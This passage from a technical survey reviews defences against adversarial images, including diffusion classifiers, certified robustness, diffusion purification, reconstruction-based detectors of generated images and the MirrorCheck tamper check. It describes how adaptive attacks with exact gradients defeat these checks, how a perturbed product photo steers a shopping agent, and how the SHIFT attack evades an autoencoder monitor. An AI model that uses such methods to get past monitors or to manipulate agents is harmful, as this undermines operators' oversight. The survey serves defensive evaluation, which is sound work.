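Later work got much better results from diffusion models. In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023) add random noise to an image and have the model predict that noise, once for each class it could be told to assume. If *E(x, y)* is the average squared error of the prediction over many noise levels when the model assumes class *y*, the classifier's answer is

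*p(y|x) = exp(−E(x, y)) / Σₖ exp(−E(x, k))*.

The classifier picks the class with the smallest error. This is class-conditional reconstruction again, but it compares the errors of different classes on the same image, rather than one error with a fixed threshold, so the thousands of nats unrelated to the class mostly cancel out. However, the classifier only outputs a label and does not flag manipulated inputs.

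Chen and colleagues derived what an ideal diffusion model would do and found that it withstood every attack in their test. This ideal is hard to reach because it has the lowest possible error on both the training and the test images, so it in effect compares an attacked image with the original. Their trained model correctly classified 93.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images, but only 35.9% under attack with a budget of 8/255.

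They raised this to 75.7% by slightly changing each image before classifying it, to make it more likely without assuming any class. Accuracy on clean images fell to 89.9%. The best classifier they tested that had been trained on attacked images reached 70.9% under the same attack budget.

Chen and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that optimised for both a wrong answer and a high likelihood, so that the additional step would leave the image unchanged. It did no better than the ordinary attack. But it used a weighted sum of the two goals with only three settings, and tests with this type of attack had overstated the robustness of other detectors. The most direct way to attack the system is with exact gradients, but these needed so much memory that they could compute them only for a version that took one step towards higher likelihood instead of five. In the same paper, they cut the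 accuracy of an earlier diffusion-based defence from 71.3% to 44.5% by attacking it more carefully. The 75.7% is therefore best read as an upper limit.

The computation required is a further obstacle. *ADBM* (2024) reports that the diffusion classifier needs several hundred times as much computation as its own competing method, which cleans images with a diffusion model and passes them to an ordinary classifier. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) found that generative classifiers coped better than ordinary ones with natural changes in the data, but described the computation needed to run them as "impractically high". According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), the competitive models on RobustBench, a public benchmark for robust classifiers, all rely on training with attacked images.

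### Guarantees within a radius

An experiment can only show that particular attacks failed. A certificate is a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the classifier's answer for a given image. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) provide such certificates for diffusion classifiers in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*.

They first prove a limit on how fast the classifier's probabilities can change as the image changes. Used alone, the limit certifies an average Euclidean distance of only 0.156. They get further with randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to the image thousands of times, classifies each noisy copy and takes a vote. If the noise has standard deviation *σ*, the winning class gets at least a share *p_A* of the votes and no other class gets more than *p_B*, then nothing within the distance

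*R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))*

can change the winner. Here Φ⁻¹ turns a share into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With *σ* = 0.25, a winner with 99% of the votes and a runner-up with 1%, *R* is 0.125 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 0.58. The shares are estimates from a sample, so the certificate carries a small, known risk of error.

An ordinary diffusion classifier is designed for clean images, so Chen and colleagues extended it to noisy ones. On CIFAR-10, they certified the correct label for 82.2% of images at a distance of 0.25, 70.7% at 0.5, 54.5% at 0.75 and 38.2% at 1.0. The attack on MagNet needed an average distance of 0.45 on the same images, slightly less than 0.5, so the guarantee covers only changes that people would hardly notice.

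The certificates also require a lot of computation. With 10,000 noisy copies, 1,000 noise levels and ten classes, one small image takes at least 100 million runs of the network, and Chen and colleagues put the figure at a billion. Other researchers use diffusion models only to remove the noise and leave the vote to an ordinary classifier. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the noise removal to each image, which improved both certified and ordinary accuracy on ImageNet.

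### A robust detector contains a robust classifier

All these certificates concern the label, whereas a reconstruction check is meant to detect tampering. Tramèr proved that detecting tampering is not much easier than labeling tampered inputs correctly, even though the defender does not have to work out what the original input was.

In the theorem, a detector is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust on a clean input *x* up to distance *ε* if it labels *x* correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within *ε*. According to the theorem, any detector that is robust up to *ε* on some share of inputs can be turned into a classifier that never rejects and is robust up to *ε*/2 on at least the same share.

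The new classifier works as follows when it receives an input *x̂*, which may be an altered version of *x*:

1. It runs the detector on *x̂*. If the detector accepts *x̂*, the classifier returns the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects *x̂*, the classifier searches for any input within *ε*/2 of *x̂* that the detector accepts, and returns the label of that input.
3. If there is none, it guesses.

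To see why this works, suppose the detector is robust on *x* and the attacker has moved *x* by at most *ε*/2 to get *x̂*. If the detector accepts *x̂*, its label is correct, because *x̂* is within *ε* of *x*. If it rejects *x̂*, the search will find an input that the detector accepts, since *x* itself is accepted and is within *ε*/2 of *x̂*. The search may find a different input *x′*, but *x′* is also within *ε*/2 of *x̂*. By the triangle inequality, *x′* is then within *ε* of *x*, so the detector labels it correctly.

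Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. Conversely, one can turn a classifier that is robust up to *ε*/2 into a detector that is robust up to *ε* by rejecting any input that has a differently labelled point within *ε*/2. If the detector accepted an altered input with a wrong label, the point halfway between it and the original would need both the correct label and the wrong one.

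A certificate can replace the search in this reverse construction, which turns a certified classifier into a tamper check with a guarantee. For example, Chen and colleagues' classifier would give a check that no attack up to a distance of 1.0 could beat on 70.7% of images. The check would reject or mislabel the other 29.3% even if nobody had tampered with them, and few operators could accept that error rate.

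### Checking claims against the theorem

Readers can use the theorem to judge a new detector before anyone has broken it. They add up its false positive rate, its rate of missed attacks and its ordinary error rate, subtract the sum from 100%, and compare the result with the best known classifier's accuracy under attack at half the distance. One detector in Tramèr's survey had rates of 20%, 19% and 5% on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean distance of 4, which leaves 56%. The best classifier then known had 10% accuracy at a distance of 2. For MNIST, the same detector's published results covered a distance of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. No detector could withstand an attacker allowed to make changes that large, because the attacker can turn one digit into another. The comparison requires actual error rates, so readers can't apply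 it to a paper that reports only an AUROC.

Results for certified systems, whose robustness figures are proven, fit the theorem closely. The best certified classifier in the survey was robust on 39% of CIFAR-10 images against changes of up to 4/255 per pixel, and the best certified detector was robust on 37% against changes of up to 8/255. Doubling the allowed changes lowered the figures to 33% and 32%.

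A reconstruction check that caught nearly all adaptive attacks on photographs would therefore be a breakthrough in robust classification. This is possible, but it would be surprising if a method as simple as an autoencoder and a threshold achieved it.

### What the theorem leaves open

The constructed classifier is far too slow to use, because step 2 searches through a huge number of possible inputs. A fast, robust detector could therefore exist even if no fast classifier were equally robust. Tramèr doubts that this helps much, because a lack of training data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computation does. He bases this judgement on experience, and the theorem doesn't settle it.

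Later theoretical work clarifies the role of computation. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) compares detecting a manipulated input with answering it correctly anyway. For classification, either both are possible or neither is. For tasks with many acceptable outputs, such as writing text, the paper constructs a case where a defender can answer correctly but provably cannot detect the manipulation, given certain cryptographic assumptions. A version of the work revised in October 2026, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025), proves that a defence that spends extra computation after seeing the input can be strictly stronger than any fixed model. This gives some support to methods that do extra work on each input, such as the diffusion classifier, which makes an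 image more likely before labelling it.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) also use cryptography in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* to show that some language models, though contrived ones, have harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can tell from innocent ones.

Finally, the theorem requires a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality. Tramèr points out that no such measure exists for adversarial patches, where the attacker may repaint one connected area of an image however they like. Two patches in different places do not combine into one patch, so the step from *x* through *x̂* to *x′* fails. A web page owner who hides an instruction in a banner is this kind of attacker, and neither the theorem nor the certificates show how well a check could work against them.

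## Diffusion models: tamper checks and detectors of AI-generated images

Diffusion models produce far more realistic images than the autoencoders in MagNet or the capsule networks. Researchers have used them for reconstruction both to find or remove tampering and to tell AI-generated images from photographs. The second use relies on the observation that a generator reconstructs its own images unusually well. A tamper check therefore flags images with a high reconstruction error, while a detector of generated images flags those with a low one. In 2026, two research groups published very successful attacks on detectors of generated images. How far these results apply to tamper checks depends on how much harder it is to lower the error than to raise it.

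### Ways to copy an image

A diffusion model normally starts with pure noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. To copy an existing picture *x*, the defender can add a limited amount of noise and let the model remove it. The noisy version is

*x_t = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε*,

where *ε* is random Gaussian noise and *a* falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level *t* rises. Because the noise is random, each run gives a different copy.

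A second method, inversion, needs no randomness. It uses a differential equation that links each image to one noise pattern. Solving the equation in one direction turns the image into noise, and solving it in the other turns the noise back into an image. An exact solution would return the original image, as the normalizing flow described earlier would in exact arithmetic. In practice, the computer takes a limited number of steps and the network's estimates are imperfect, so the result differs slightly from the original. This difference is the reconstruction error.

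The defender can also search for a starting noise from which the model generates something close to the input. Generators such as Stable Diffusion run the diffusion process on a version of the image compressed by an autoencoder. With these generators, the defender can also skip diffusion and use the autoencoder to encode and decode the image once.

### Choosing the noise level

Partial noising needs enough noise to remove the tampering, but too much causes the model to generate content that wasn't in the input. Suppose *a* is 0.9 and pixel values run from −1 to 1. Each value then shrinks by about 5% and receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. An attack with a budget of 8/255, or 0.063 on this scale, can change each value by up to about a fifth of that standard deviation.

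However, the attack changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image in a coordinated way. If it uses the full budget on every value, it shifts the noisy image by about 3.3 in one direction, while the noise typically shifts the image by only 0.32 in any single direction. The noise therefore hides the attack in each pixel without erasing it from the image as a whole. Whether the attack survives depends on how the network removes the noise.

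In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) tested how the noise level affects robustness on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who knew even the random noise the defence would use. After 10 noise steps, a classifier given the reconstructed copies labelled 0.1% of attacked images correctly. Its accuracy rose to 8.6% after 50 steps, 23.7% after 100 and 35.3% after 150. At 100 steps, it labelled 85.8% of clean images correctly.

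On average, the copies were farther from the clean images (a distance of 3.64) than the attacked images were (1.08), so they were not restored originals. The model's own random noise influenced the copy about 170 times as much as small changes to the input did. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) likewise reports that diffusion models substantially change even clean inputs, whereas blurring and JPEG compression barely change them. This is a problem for a tamper check because a plain pixel distance between input and copy would mostly measure the model's own changes.

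The diffusion model squeezes similar images together. When Liu and Wei held the noise fixed, inputs scattered at a distance of about 1.0 around a clean image produced copies only 0.24 from their common centre. The model mainly shrinks changes that move an image off the surface of normal images, and largely preserves changes along that surface. An attacker who stays on the surface, as in the three-dimensional example above, would therefore keep most of the gain.

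### A near-perfect score on handwritten characters

*DiffDefense* (Silva, Seidenari and Del Bimbo, 2023) uses the search method to check for tampering. It generates an image from random noise, measures the mean squared difference from the input, and adjusts the starting noise to reduce that difference. Making a copy takes 0.28 seconds with five starting points and five rounds of adjustment. The final difference was much smaller for clean images than for attacked ones, and the check reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1 against five standard attacks.

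These attacks did not target the reconstruction error. Silva and colleagues call an attack white-box when the attacker knows the classifier, and they describe no attack that also searched for an image the diffusion model could reconstruct well. The result therefore shows that ordinary attacks raise the error, as earlier work with simpler autoencoders had found.

The test was also fairly easy. The images were small pictures of digits and Japanese characters, and the reported budget of 0.3 per pixel allows a total distance of up to 0.3 × √784 = 8.4. Carlini and Wagner's attack on MagNet, which did account for the defence, needed an average distance of only 2.25 on digits. The range of 0.99 to 1 also excludes two attacks designed to make small changes, which the paper plots separately. One of them penalises the same mix of distances as the attack that got past MagNet without accounting for it.

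### Re-evaluations of diffusion purification

Researchers have tested diffusion models much more thoroughly as purifiers than as tamper checks. Like MagNet's reformer, a purifier passes its reconstructed copy to the protected model and flags nothing. The tests still matter for tamper checks because they show how far an attacker can control what a diffusion model reconstructs.

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, the best-known purifier, which uses partial noising. The paper reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack with a budget of 8/255. It also reported higher accuracy under a gradient-free attack than under gradient-based ones, and presented this as evidence that DiffPure's robustness was not due to gradient masking, where attacks fail because the gradients they use are misleading.

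Later tests showed that DiffPure's apparent robustness in the 2022 test was due in large part to faulty gradients. An attacker uses gradients to calculate how each pixel affects the classifier's output. With DiffPure, this calculation has to run backwards through dozens of denoising steps, and storing them all takes too much memory. The 2022 test instead used an approximation called the adjoint method, which *ADBM* describes as flawed for this purpose. Another shortcut is to assume that the purifier returns its input unchanged. This works for JPEG compression but not for diffusion models, because they alter even clean images.

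Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, calculated exact gradients by storing only the intermediate images and recalculating everything else, which kept memory use constant and doubled the time. DiffPure's accuracy under attack was 41.8% with exact gradients, compared with 86.1% with the shortcut that ignores the purifier.

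The estimates had begun to fall in 2023. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) found that projected gradient descent, averaged over many random draws of the noise, beat the standard suite of attacks used in the original test. Liu and Wei cite its estimate as 46.84% and *ADBM*'s as 45.83%. *DiffAttack* (2023), which also tries to make the intermediate images deviate from their normal path, reported 46.88%.

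Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, then found errors in the earlier attempts at exact gradients. Some had averaged over too few draws, and others probably rounded the time steps differently in the forward and backward calculations. The most dramatic case was MimicDiffusion, a purifier that generates its copy from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. Its developers reported 92.67% accuracy under attack, but their gradients left out the guidance, the only path by which the input affects the answer. When the attack used correct gradients, a majority vote over 128 copies gave the right answer for 25.78% of images.

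Other errors made DiffPure look weaker than it was. When Du and colleagues reran DiffAttack and averaged the classifier's answers over 50 copies of each final image, DiffPure's accuracy was 61.57%, compared with the 46.88% originally reported. They warn that stopping at the first copy that fools the classifier can exaggerate an attack's success, because that copy may have fooled it by chance.

The table gives results for DiffPure and a close variant on CIFAR-10. The budget was 8/255, except in the last row.

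| Test | What counted as a correct answer | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* | One random copy, with approximate gradients | 70.6% |
| Du and colleagues | Average over 50 copies | 42.8% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Majority of 10 copies | 39.5% |
| Liu and Wei | One copy, with the noise known to the attacker | 23.7% |
| Kassis and colleagues | All of 10 copies | 17.2% |
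| Kassis and colleagues, low-frequency attack | Majority of 128 copies | 2.7–3.1% |

The low-frequency attack changes neighbouring pixels together, producing broad, smooth changes that random noise masks less easily than isolated changes to single pixels. Kassis and colleagues limited the visual difference measured by LPIPS, which compares images by the features an image-recognition network extracts, rather than the change to each pixel. On ImageNet, accuracy fell to zero even with voting. *TARO* (2026) confirms 0.0% accuracy for another version of DiffPure and reports that its own diffusion-based defence holds up substantially better against the same attack.

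Diffusion purification provides some protection against small changes, since the same classifiers fail almost completely without it. But about 40% is a more realistic figure than 70%, and the protection nearly disappears when the attacker is allowed to make smooth changes that people are unlikely to notice.

### What randomness contributes

Liu and Wei tested a DiffPure variant and found that once the attacker knew the random noise, accuracy under attack fell from 71.9% to 23.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 63.7% to 29.5% on ImageNet. They conclude that most of the apparent robustness came from the attacker preparing for one random draw and facing another. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also found that purifiers lost most of their robustness only when the attacker knew all the random values.

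*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) reached a different conclusion. When it made DiffPure deterministic by using the same noise every time, robustness fell only from 88% to 67%. However, 88% is higher than even DiffPure's original result on CIFAR-10, so the attack was probably weak or the setting easier. The later tests are probably a better guide to where the robustness comes from.

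A real attacker would not normally know the noise in advance, so randomness hinders an attacker who has only one attempt. Like MagNet's random choice of autoencoder, it helps much less against one who can try again. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) criticise tests with a single copy in *DiffHammer* for underestimating this risk. If many agents visited a manipulated web page, for example, each visit would give the attacker a new random draw.

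The computation needed for these attacks offers defenders little protection either, because an attacker may need only one image that works. *Keep It Real* (2025) attacked only 16 images a day on each high-end processor when the purifier used nine denoising steps. At that rate, testing a defence on thousands of images takes researchers a lot of computation.

### Purifying what an agent sees

Nearly all of these experiments used small photographs or photographs of single objects. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested purifiers on inputs closer to those of a screenshot monitor. An agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that reads images and text, had to choose one of five products on a shop page. The attacker altered the photo of a wrong product by up to 64/255 per pixel, a visible change that leaves the product recognisable.

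Without a defence, one type of attack made the agent choose the attacker's product on 37 of 60 pages. With a diffusion purifier, the agent chose correctly on 85.0% of the pages, even when the researchers counted only the most damaging attack for each page. Simpler treatments, such as JPEG compression or added noise, reached at most 40.0% at settings that reduced accuracy on clean pages no more than the purifier did. As in MagNet's main tests, the attackers knew the agent's model but not the purifier, so the 85.0% is not comparable to the DiffPure results above, where the attackers took the purifier into account.

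Small text made purification more difficult. The purifier's standard procedure shrinks an image to 256 by 256 pixels, which lowered the agent's accuracy on questions about text in photographs by 35.7 percentage points. Cutting the image into overlapping tiles and purifying them at full resolution reduced the loss to 4.0 points, but only with a vote over 20 copies. When the scores of four copies were averaged instead, the loss was 10.8 points. A reconstruction check on screenshots would face the same difficulty, because badly copied text would raise the reconstruction error of harmless pages.

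Lin and colleagues also tried purifiers that estimate from each page how much noise to add and where. On the shop pages, these gave no more robustness than one fixed noise level. This result counts against any scheme that chooses the noise level by first locating the tampering.

### Telling generated images from photographs

Detectors of AI-generated images use reconstruction differently. An image from a generator should lie on or near the surface of images that the generator can produce, so the same model should copy it well. A photograph may lie further away and come back with a larger error. Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Fragile Reconstruction*, tested three detectors based on this idea:

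- DIRE turns the image into noise and back by inversion. It gives the absolute difference between the image and the copy at each pixel to a classifier, which has learned from examples what the differences look like for generated images and for photographs.
- LaRE² compresses the image, adds noise once, and measures how badly the diffusion model predicts that noise. The diffusion classifiers described earlier compare the same kind of error across classes. LaRE² averages it over several draws and gives the result to a trained classifier, together with the image.
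- AEROBLADE uses only the generator's autoencoder and needs no training. Its score is *LPIPS(x, d(e(x)))*, the visual difference between the image and its copy, and it labels the image as generated if the score is below a threshold.

Jiang and colleagues used four generators: ADM, Stable Diffusion 1.5, FLUX and VQDM. For each generator, they prepared a test set of 5,000 photographs and 5,000 generated images and set up a version of each of the three detectors, for a total of twelve. The detectors worked well on unaltered images, at least when the images came from the generator they had been set up for.

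The attacker, who had full knowledge of the detector, then changed each pixel by at most 8/255 to make it give the wrong answer. Accuracy fell to nearly 0% for all twelve. Since guessing would give 50%, the attack must have reversed almost every answer, making photographs look generated and generated images look real. Jiang and colleagues computed the gradients with the adjoint method, which had been too inaccurate to test DiffPure properly but was good enough here. When the attacker could change each pixel by at most 1/255, AEROBLADE was still about 20% accurate, while DIRE still failed completely.

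In the black-box test, the attacker knew neither the detection method nor the generator behind the target, and computed the image changes using a different detector. The target detectors' average accuracy was between 49% and 52%. Random noise of the same size lowered accuracy far less in some cases, leaving DIRE at about 85% and LaRE² at about 75% on FLUX images, so the attack did more than degrade the pictures.

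Jiang and colleagues found that the detectors usually gave every attacked image the same label, which is right for half of a balanced test set. An accuracy of 50% can therefore mean that all the fakes passed or that none did, depending on whether the label was "photograph" or "generated". When they tested the detectors on pure noise, AEROBLADE always labelled it "photograph", while DIRE trained on ADM images always labelled it "generated". So a black-box attack may make a detector useless without helping someone who wants to hide a particular fake.

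### A faint signal

Jiang and colleagues attribute the failures to a low signal-to-noise ratio. If *φ(x)* is what the detector measures for an image, such as DIRE's map of pixel differences, the relative effect of an attack is

*ρ(x) = ‖φ(x_adv) − φ(x)‖ / ‖φ(x)‖*,

where *x_adv* is the attacked image. For DIRE, *ρ* averaged about 0.9, so the attack changed the measurement by nearly as much as the whole original measurement. The differences between an image and its copy are so small to begin with that a faint perturbation can swamp them. LaRE² had lower values.

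This account fits the results of two attempted countermeasures. One was adversarial training, in which the detector learns from attacked images. DIRE's accuracy under attack stayed at 0% for three generators and reached 3.4% for the fourth, and it also misclassified many clean images. LaRE²'s accuracy under attack rose to between 23% and 39% for three generators and to 90.3% for FLUX, where *ρ* was particularly low.

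Running full attacks during training would have taken too much computation, so Jiang and colleagues altered DIRE's difference maps directly and, for LaRE², ignored the gradients that pass through the reconstruction error. Full attacks might have trained the detectors better. LaRE² also takes the image itself as input, so its success on FLUX may not come from the reconstruction error.

The other countermeasure was to purify each image with a diffusion model before testing it. Accuracy on attacked images stayed near 50% in most cases. The attack had already been through a similar process of adding and removing noise, so purification did little to remove it. Purification also harmed detection of unaltered images, where accuracy fell to 62.8% for DIRE, 51.1% for LaRE² and 53.8% for AEROBLADE. A purified photograph is partly the product of a diffusion model, so it lacks the difference from generated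 images that the detectors rely on.

### Attacks that ignore the detector

Demchenko and colleagues attacked AEROBLADE and two refinements of it, HFI and RDD. HFI subtracts the reconstruction error of a blurred version of the image, so plain backgrounds count for less. RDD also compares the image with a rotated version, since generated images become harder to reconstruct when rotated. Their test used 300 generated images from Midjourney, FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, and 100 photographs.

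The attacker altered only the generated images and did not need to know which detector was in use. One attack pushed the image's code as far as possible from its original code. The other directly increased the LPIPS distance between the image and its copy. Detection became unreliable, with an AUROC of 0.5 or less, at a budget of 3/255 or 4/255. An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector is more likely than not to score an altered fake as more like a photograph than a real photograph.

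The second attack was more effective but also more visible. At 3/255, the LPIPS distance between the original and the altered image was about 0.38, compared with 0.24 for the first attack. Both values are well above the limit of 0.05 that Kassis and colleagues set for changes nobody should notice, although the two groups may have computed LPIPS differently.

Images on the internet are usually compressed and resized, which might remove the perturbation. Light JPEG compression or slight blurring helped the detectors a little. Stronger compression or blurring cancelled this benefit because it also made unaltered images harder to classify. In general, the altered fakes still got past the detectors.

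RDD's optional second score, which tests how well the diffusion model itself, and not just the autoencoder, can reconstruct the image's code, became more useful under attack. For unaltered Midjourney images, its AUROC was close to 0.5. As the perturbation grew, the score got better at separating the altered fakes from photographs, because the attack had made the fakes less like the images the diffusion model had learned to generate. The effect was strong for the first attack and considerably weaker for the second. The attacker had not tried to control this score, but the result illustrates that raising the reconstruction error makes the image abnormal in other ways.

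### Raising the error and lowering it

To pass off a generated image as a photograph, an attacker has to raise its reconstruction error. Almost any disturbance that the diffusion model cannot reproduce will do this, and the image only has to keep looking right to people. To get a manipulated input past a tamper check, an attacker has to keep the error low while still making the protected model misjudge the input. These two requirements can conflict, because the changes that fool a model most easily tend to move the input off the manifold of normal images.

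Because an error cannot fall below zero, an attacker can lower AEROBLADE's score by at most 100%, but there is no comparable limit on raising it. Jiang and colleagues observed this asymmetry, with *ρ* becoming extremely large for generated images but staying limited for photographs.

The near-0% accuracies therefore do not directly apply to tamper checks. Neither does the finding that attacks on one autoencoder easily worked on others, although Carlini and Wagner's attack did transfer between MagNet's similarly designed autoencoders.

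Other findings do carry over to tamper checks. Attackers can compute useful gradients through long chains of diffusion steps, so the complexity of the reconstruction offers no lasting protection. They can also lower the reconstruction error. AEROBLADE classifies an image by its error alone, so an accuracy near 0% means that the attack brought nearly every photograph's error below the threshold, with changes of at most 8/255. However, the attack did not have to fool a second model at the same time. Raising the error is also easy, so an attacker could make harmless inputs look suspicious and flood the operator of a tamper check with false alarms.

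*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests SHIFT, an attack on agents that play video games or drive a simulated car from camera images. SHIFT replaces what the agent sees with an image from a diffusion model. The generation process favours images that fit the recent past, lead the agent to a bad decision and have a low reconstruction error under an autoencoder trained on normal images, which can help them pass a tamper check. In the driving simulator, for example, the attack removed pedestrians from a crossing.

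In the game Freeway, SHIFT did more harm than conventional attacks, with a lower reconstruction error. An agent that scored 34.1 without an attack scored 21.8 or 10.6 under two versions of SHIFT, even with a defence that cleans its observations with a diffusion model. Conventional attacks only reduced the score to between 26.8 and 30.8. The reconstruction error was about 1.0 for SHIFT's images and between 3.4 and 9.3 for those of the conventional attacks. Pushing SHIFT harder towards causing bad decisions did raise its error.

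This attacker had several advantages. They could replace the whole image, knew the agent and its defences, and used the same autoencoder to guide the attack and to measure the error. A tamper check with a different autoencoder might have measured larger errors. The attacker also changed what the image showed. A small perturbation budget would not allow this, but the owner of a web page can do it freely.

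The comparison with the faintest conventional attack is the most worrying for a tamper check. That attack changed each pixel by at most 1/255, a total distance of at most 0.33 for an 84 by 84 pixel frame, and its images had a reconstruction error of 3.45. Untouched frames therefore probably have an error of about 3, which would mean that the autoencoder copied SHIFT's false images better than real ones. This would be consistent with detectors such as DIRE, which work because generated images are easy to reconstruct. An attacker who uses a generative model to produce the manipulated input may get a low reconstruction error with little extra effort.

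## MirrorCheck: redrawing an image from its caption

The SHIFT attack worked because an autoencoder could copy a false picture as well as a true one, so an accurate copy does not show that the protected model interpreted the picture correctly. MirrorCheck protects vision-language models, which take an image as input and answer in text, by making the copy depend on the model's interpretation. The protected model captions the image, a text-to-image model draws a new picture from the caption, and an image encoder compares the content of the two pictures. If an attack makes the model caption a leopard as a horseman, the new picture shows a horseman instead of a leopard.

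The capsule networks used the same principle, but only with ten classes, and the members of each class look alike. A caption can describe almost any scene, so MirrorCheck has no fixed list of categories.

### The caption as a code

Fares, Ziu and colleagues (2024), in *MirrorCheck*, compute the similarity

*s(x) = cos(I(x), I(G(F(x))))*,

where *F* is the protected model, which turns the image *x* into a caption, *G* is the generator that draws the caption, and *I* is an encoder that turns a picture into a vector representing its content. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The check flags the image if *s(x)* is below a threshold. In effect, the protected model and the generator form an autoencoder whose code is a sentence. All the parts are existing models, so the defender does not have to train anything.

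In one example, the protected model captioned a photograph as a leopard lying on a rock next to a field. The generator, Stable Diffusion, drew that scene, and its similarity to the photograph averaged 0.87 across five encoders. After an attack altered the photograph, the model captioned it as a man on a horse jumping over a fence, and the similarity dropped to 0.57.

Even a correct caption does not specify the leopard's pose, the light or the shape of the rock, so two images that match the caption can differ in nearly every pixel. *CycleCap* (2026), which uses the same loop from image to caption and back to train captioning models, describes the mapping between images and text as many-to-many.

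Comparing content also helps MirrorCheck detect perturbations too faint for a pixel distance to pick up, because an attack that replaces the caption also replaces the whole redrawn picture. The more the attack changes the caption's meaning, the more the redrawn picture should differ from the input.

A simpler check would compare the image directly with its caption. Fares and colleagues decided against this because earlier research had found that models that match images to text handle word order and verbs poorly. In a revised version of their paper, they tested the direct comparison using CLIP, a widely used pair of encoders trained to give matching images and texts similar vectors. This method correctly classified only 51% to 62% of images as clean or attacked, where guessing would give 50%.

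### New ways to fail

The similarity can also be low for an untampered image if the caption or the redrawn image is poor. *Evaluating Image Caption via Cycle-consistent Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) uses the same loop to grade captioning models and treats a low score as a sign of a bad caption.

Even strong models lose content when they caption and redraw an image. *Saying the Unsaid* (2025) repeatedly captioned and redrew pictures with GPT-4o and DALL-E 3, OpenAI's standard combination until newer image generators replaced it. After five rounds, a picture's single concept had disappeared or turned into something else in 26.4% of cases. MirrorCheck uses one round, which would correspond to a loss of about 6% if the losses were spread evenly.

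The encoder is a more serious weakness because an attacker can fool it too. Many vision-language models use a CLIP encoder to process images, so an attack on the protected model may also work on the encoder MirrorCheck uses to detect it. Both would then encode the altered leopard image as a horseman, so it would match the horseman redrawn from the caption.

Something like this happened in tests by Fares and colleagues. One attack altered photographs so that an image encoder would represent them like pictures that matched a caption the attacker chose. For UniDiffuser, one of the protected models, four of the five CLIP encoders gave the attacked images a much lower average similarity than clean ones, but the fifth, ViT-B/32, gave them a higher one (0.804 against 0.751). In the revised tests, a check using only ViT-B/32 classified 37% of these images correctly, while checks using any one of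 the other four encoders classified 87% to 92% correctly.

This is probably because the attack had been computed on ViT-B/32, a risk that Fares and colleagues mention. But this may not fully explain the result, because the same encoder reached 90% when the images came from a different generator, ControlNet.

### Tests on 2,000 images

The main tests in the revised version used 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images for each setting. The best-documented attacks start from ImageNet photographs, change each pixel by at most 8/255, and are designed to make the model produce a particular wrong caption. The attacker did not take MirrorCheck into account.

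The comparison included MagNet's autoencoders and DiffPure, retrained or adapted for this task, and two detectors built for vision-language models, CIDER and JailGuard. CIDER checks how the match between an image and the user's text changes when a diffusion model removes noise from the image. JailGuard alters the input in several ways and flags it if the model's answers diverge. The table gives the share of images that each method classified correctly, with a range where the researchers used several attacks. The MirrorCheck column is for the version with random choices, described below.

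| Protected model | MagNet | DiffPure | CIDER | JailGuard | MirrorCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | 0.74–0.85 | 0.80–0.81 | 0.80–0.84 | 0.81–0.83 | 0.95–0.98 |
| BLIP | 0.60–0.65 | 0.71–0.76 | 0.81–0.85 | 0.79–0.84 | 0.93–0.97 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.73–0.85 | 0.79–0.83 | 0.77–0.87 | 0.80–0.89 | 0.94–0.99 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.56–0.65 | 0.67–0.69 | 0.79–0.83 | 0.81–0.83 | 0.90–0.92 |
| LLaVA | – | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
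| OpenFlamingo | – | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

MirrorCheck was clearly the best of these methods on the first four models. On LLaVA it only matched JailGuard, and on OpenFlamingo and MiniGPT-4 it did worse than both CIDER and JailGuard. MirrorCheck misjudged a third of the images on MiniGPT-4.

A separate set of similarity scores suggests why. With UniDiffuser as the generator, clean images averaged 0.65 on MiniGPT-4, compared with 0.70 to 0.76 on the first four models in the table. Attacked images scored 0.56, compared with 0.48 to 0.56. The gap between clean and attacked images was only 0.08, less than half the gap on any of the other four models. When a model's captions lead to poor drawings of clean images, those images score closer to attacked ones, and the check has more trouble telling them apart.

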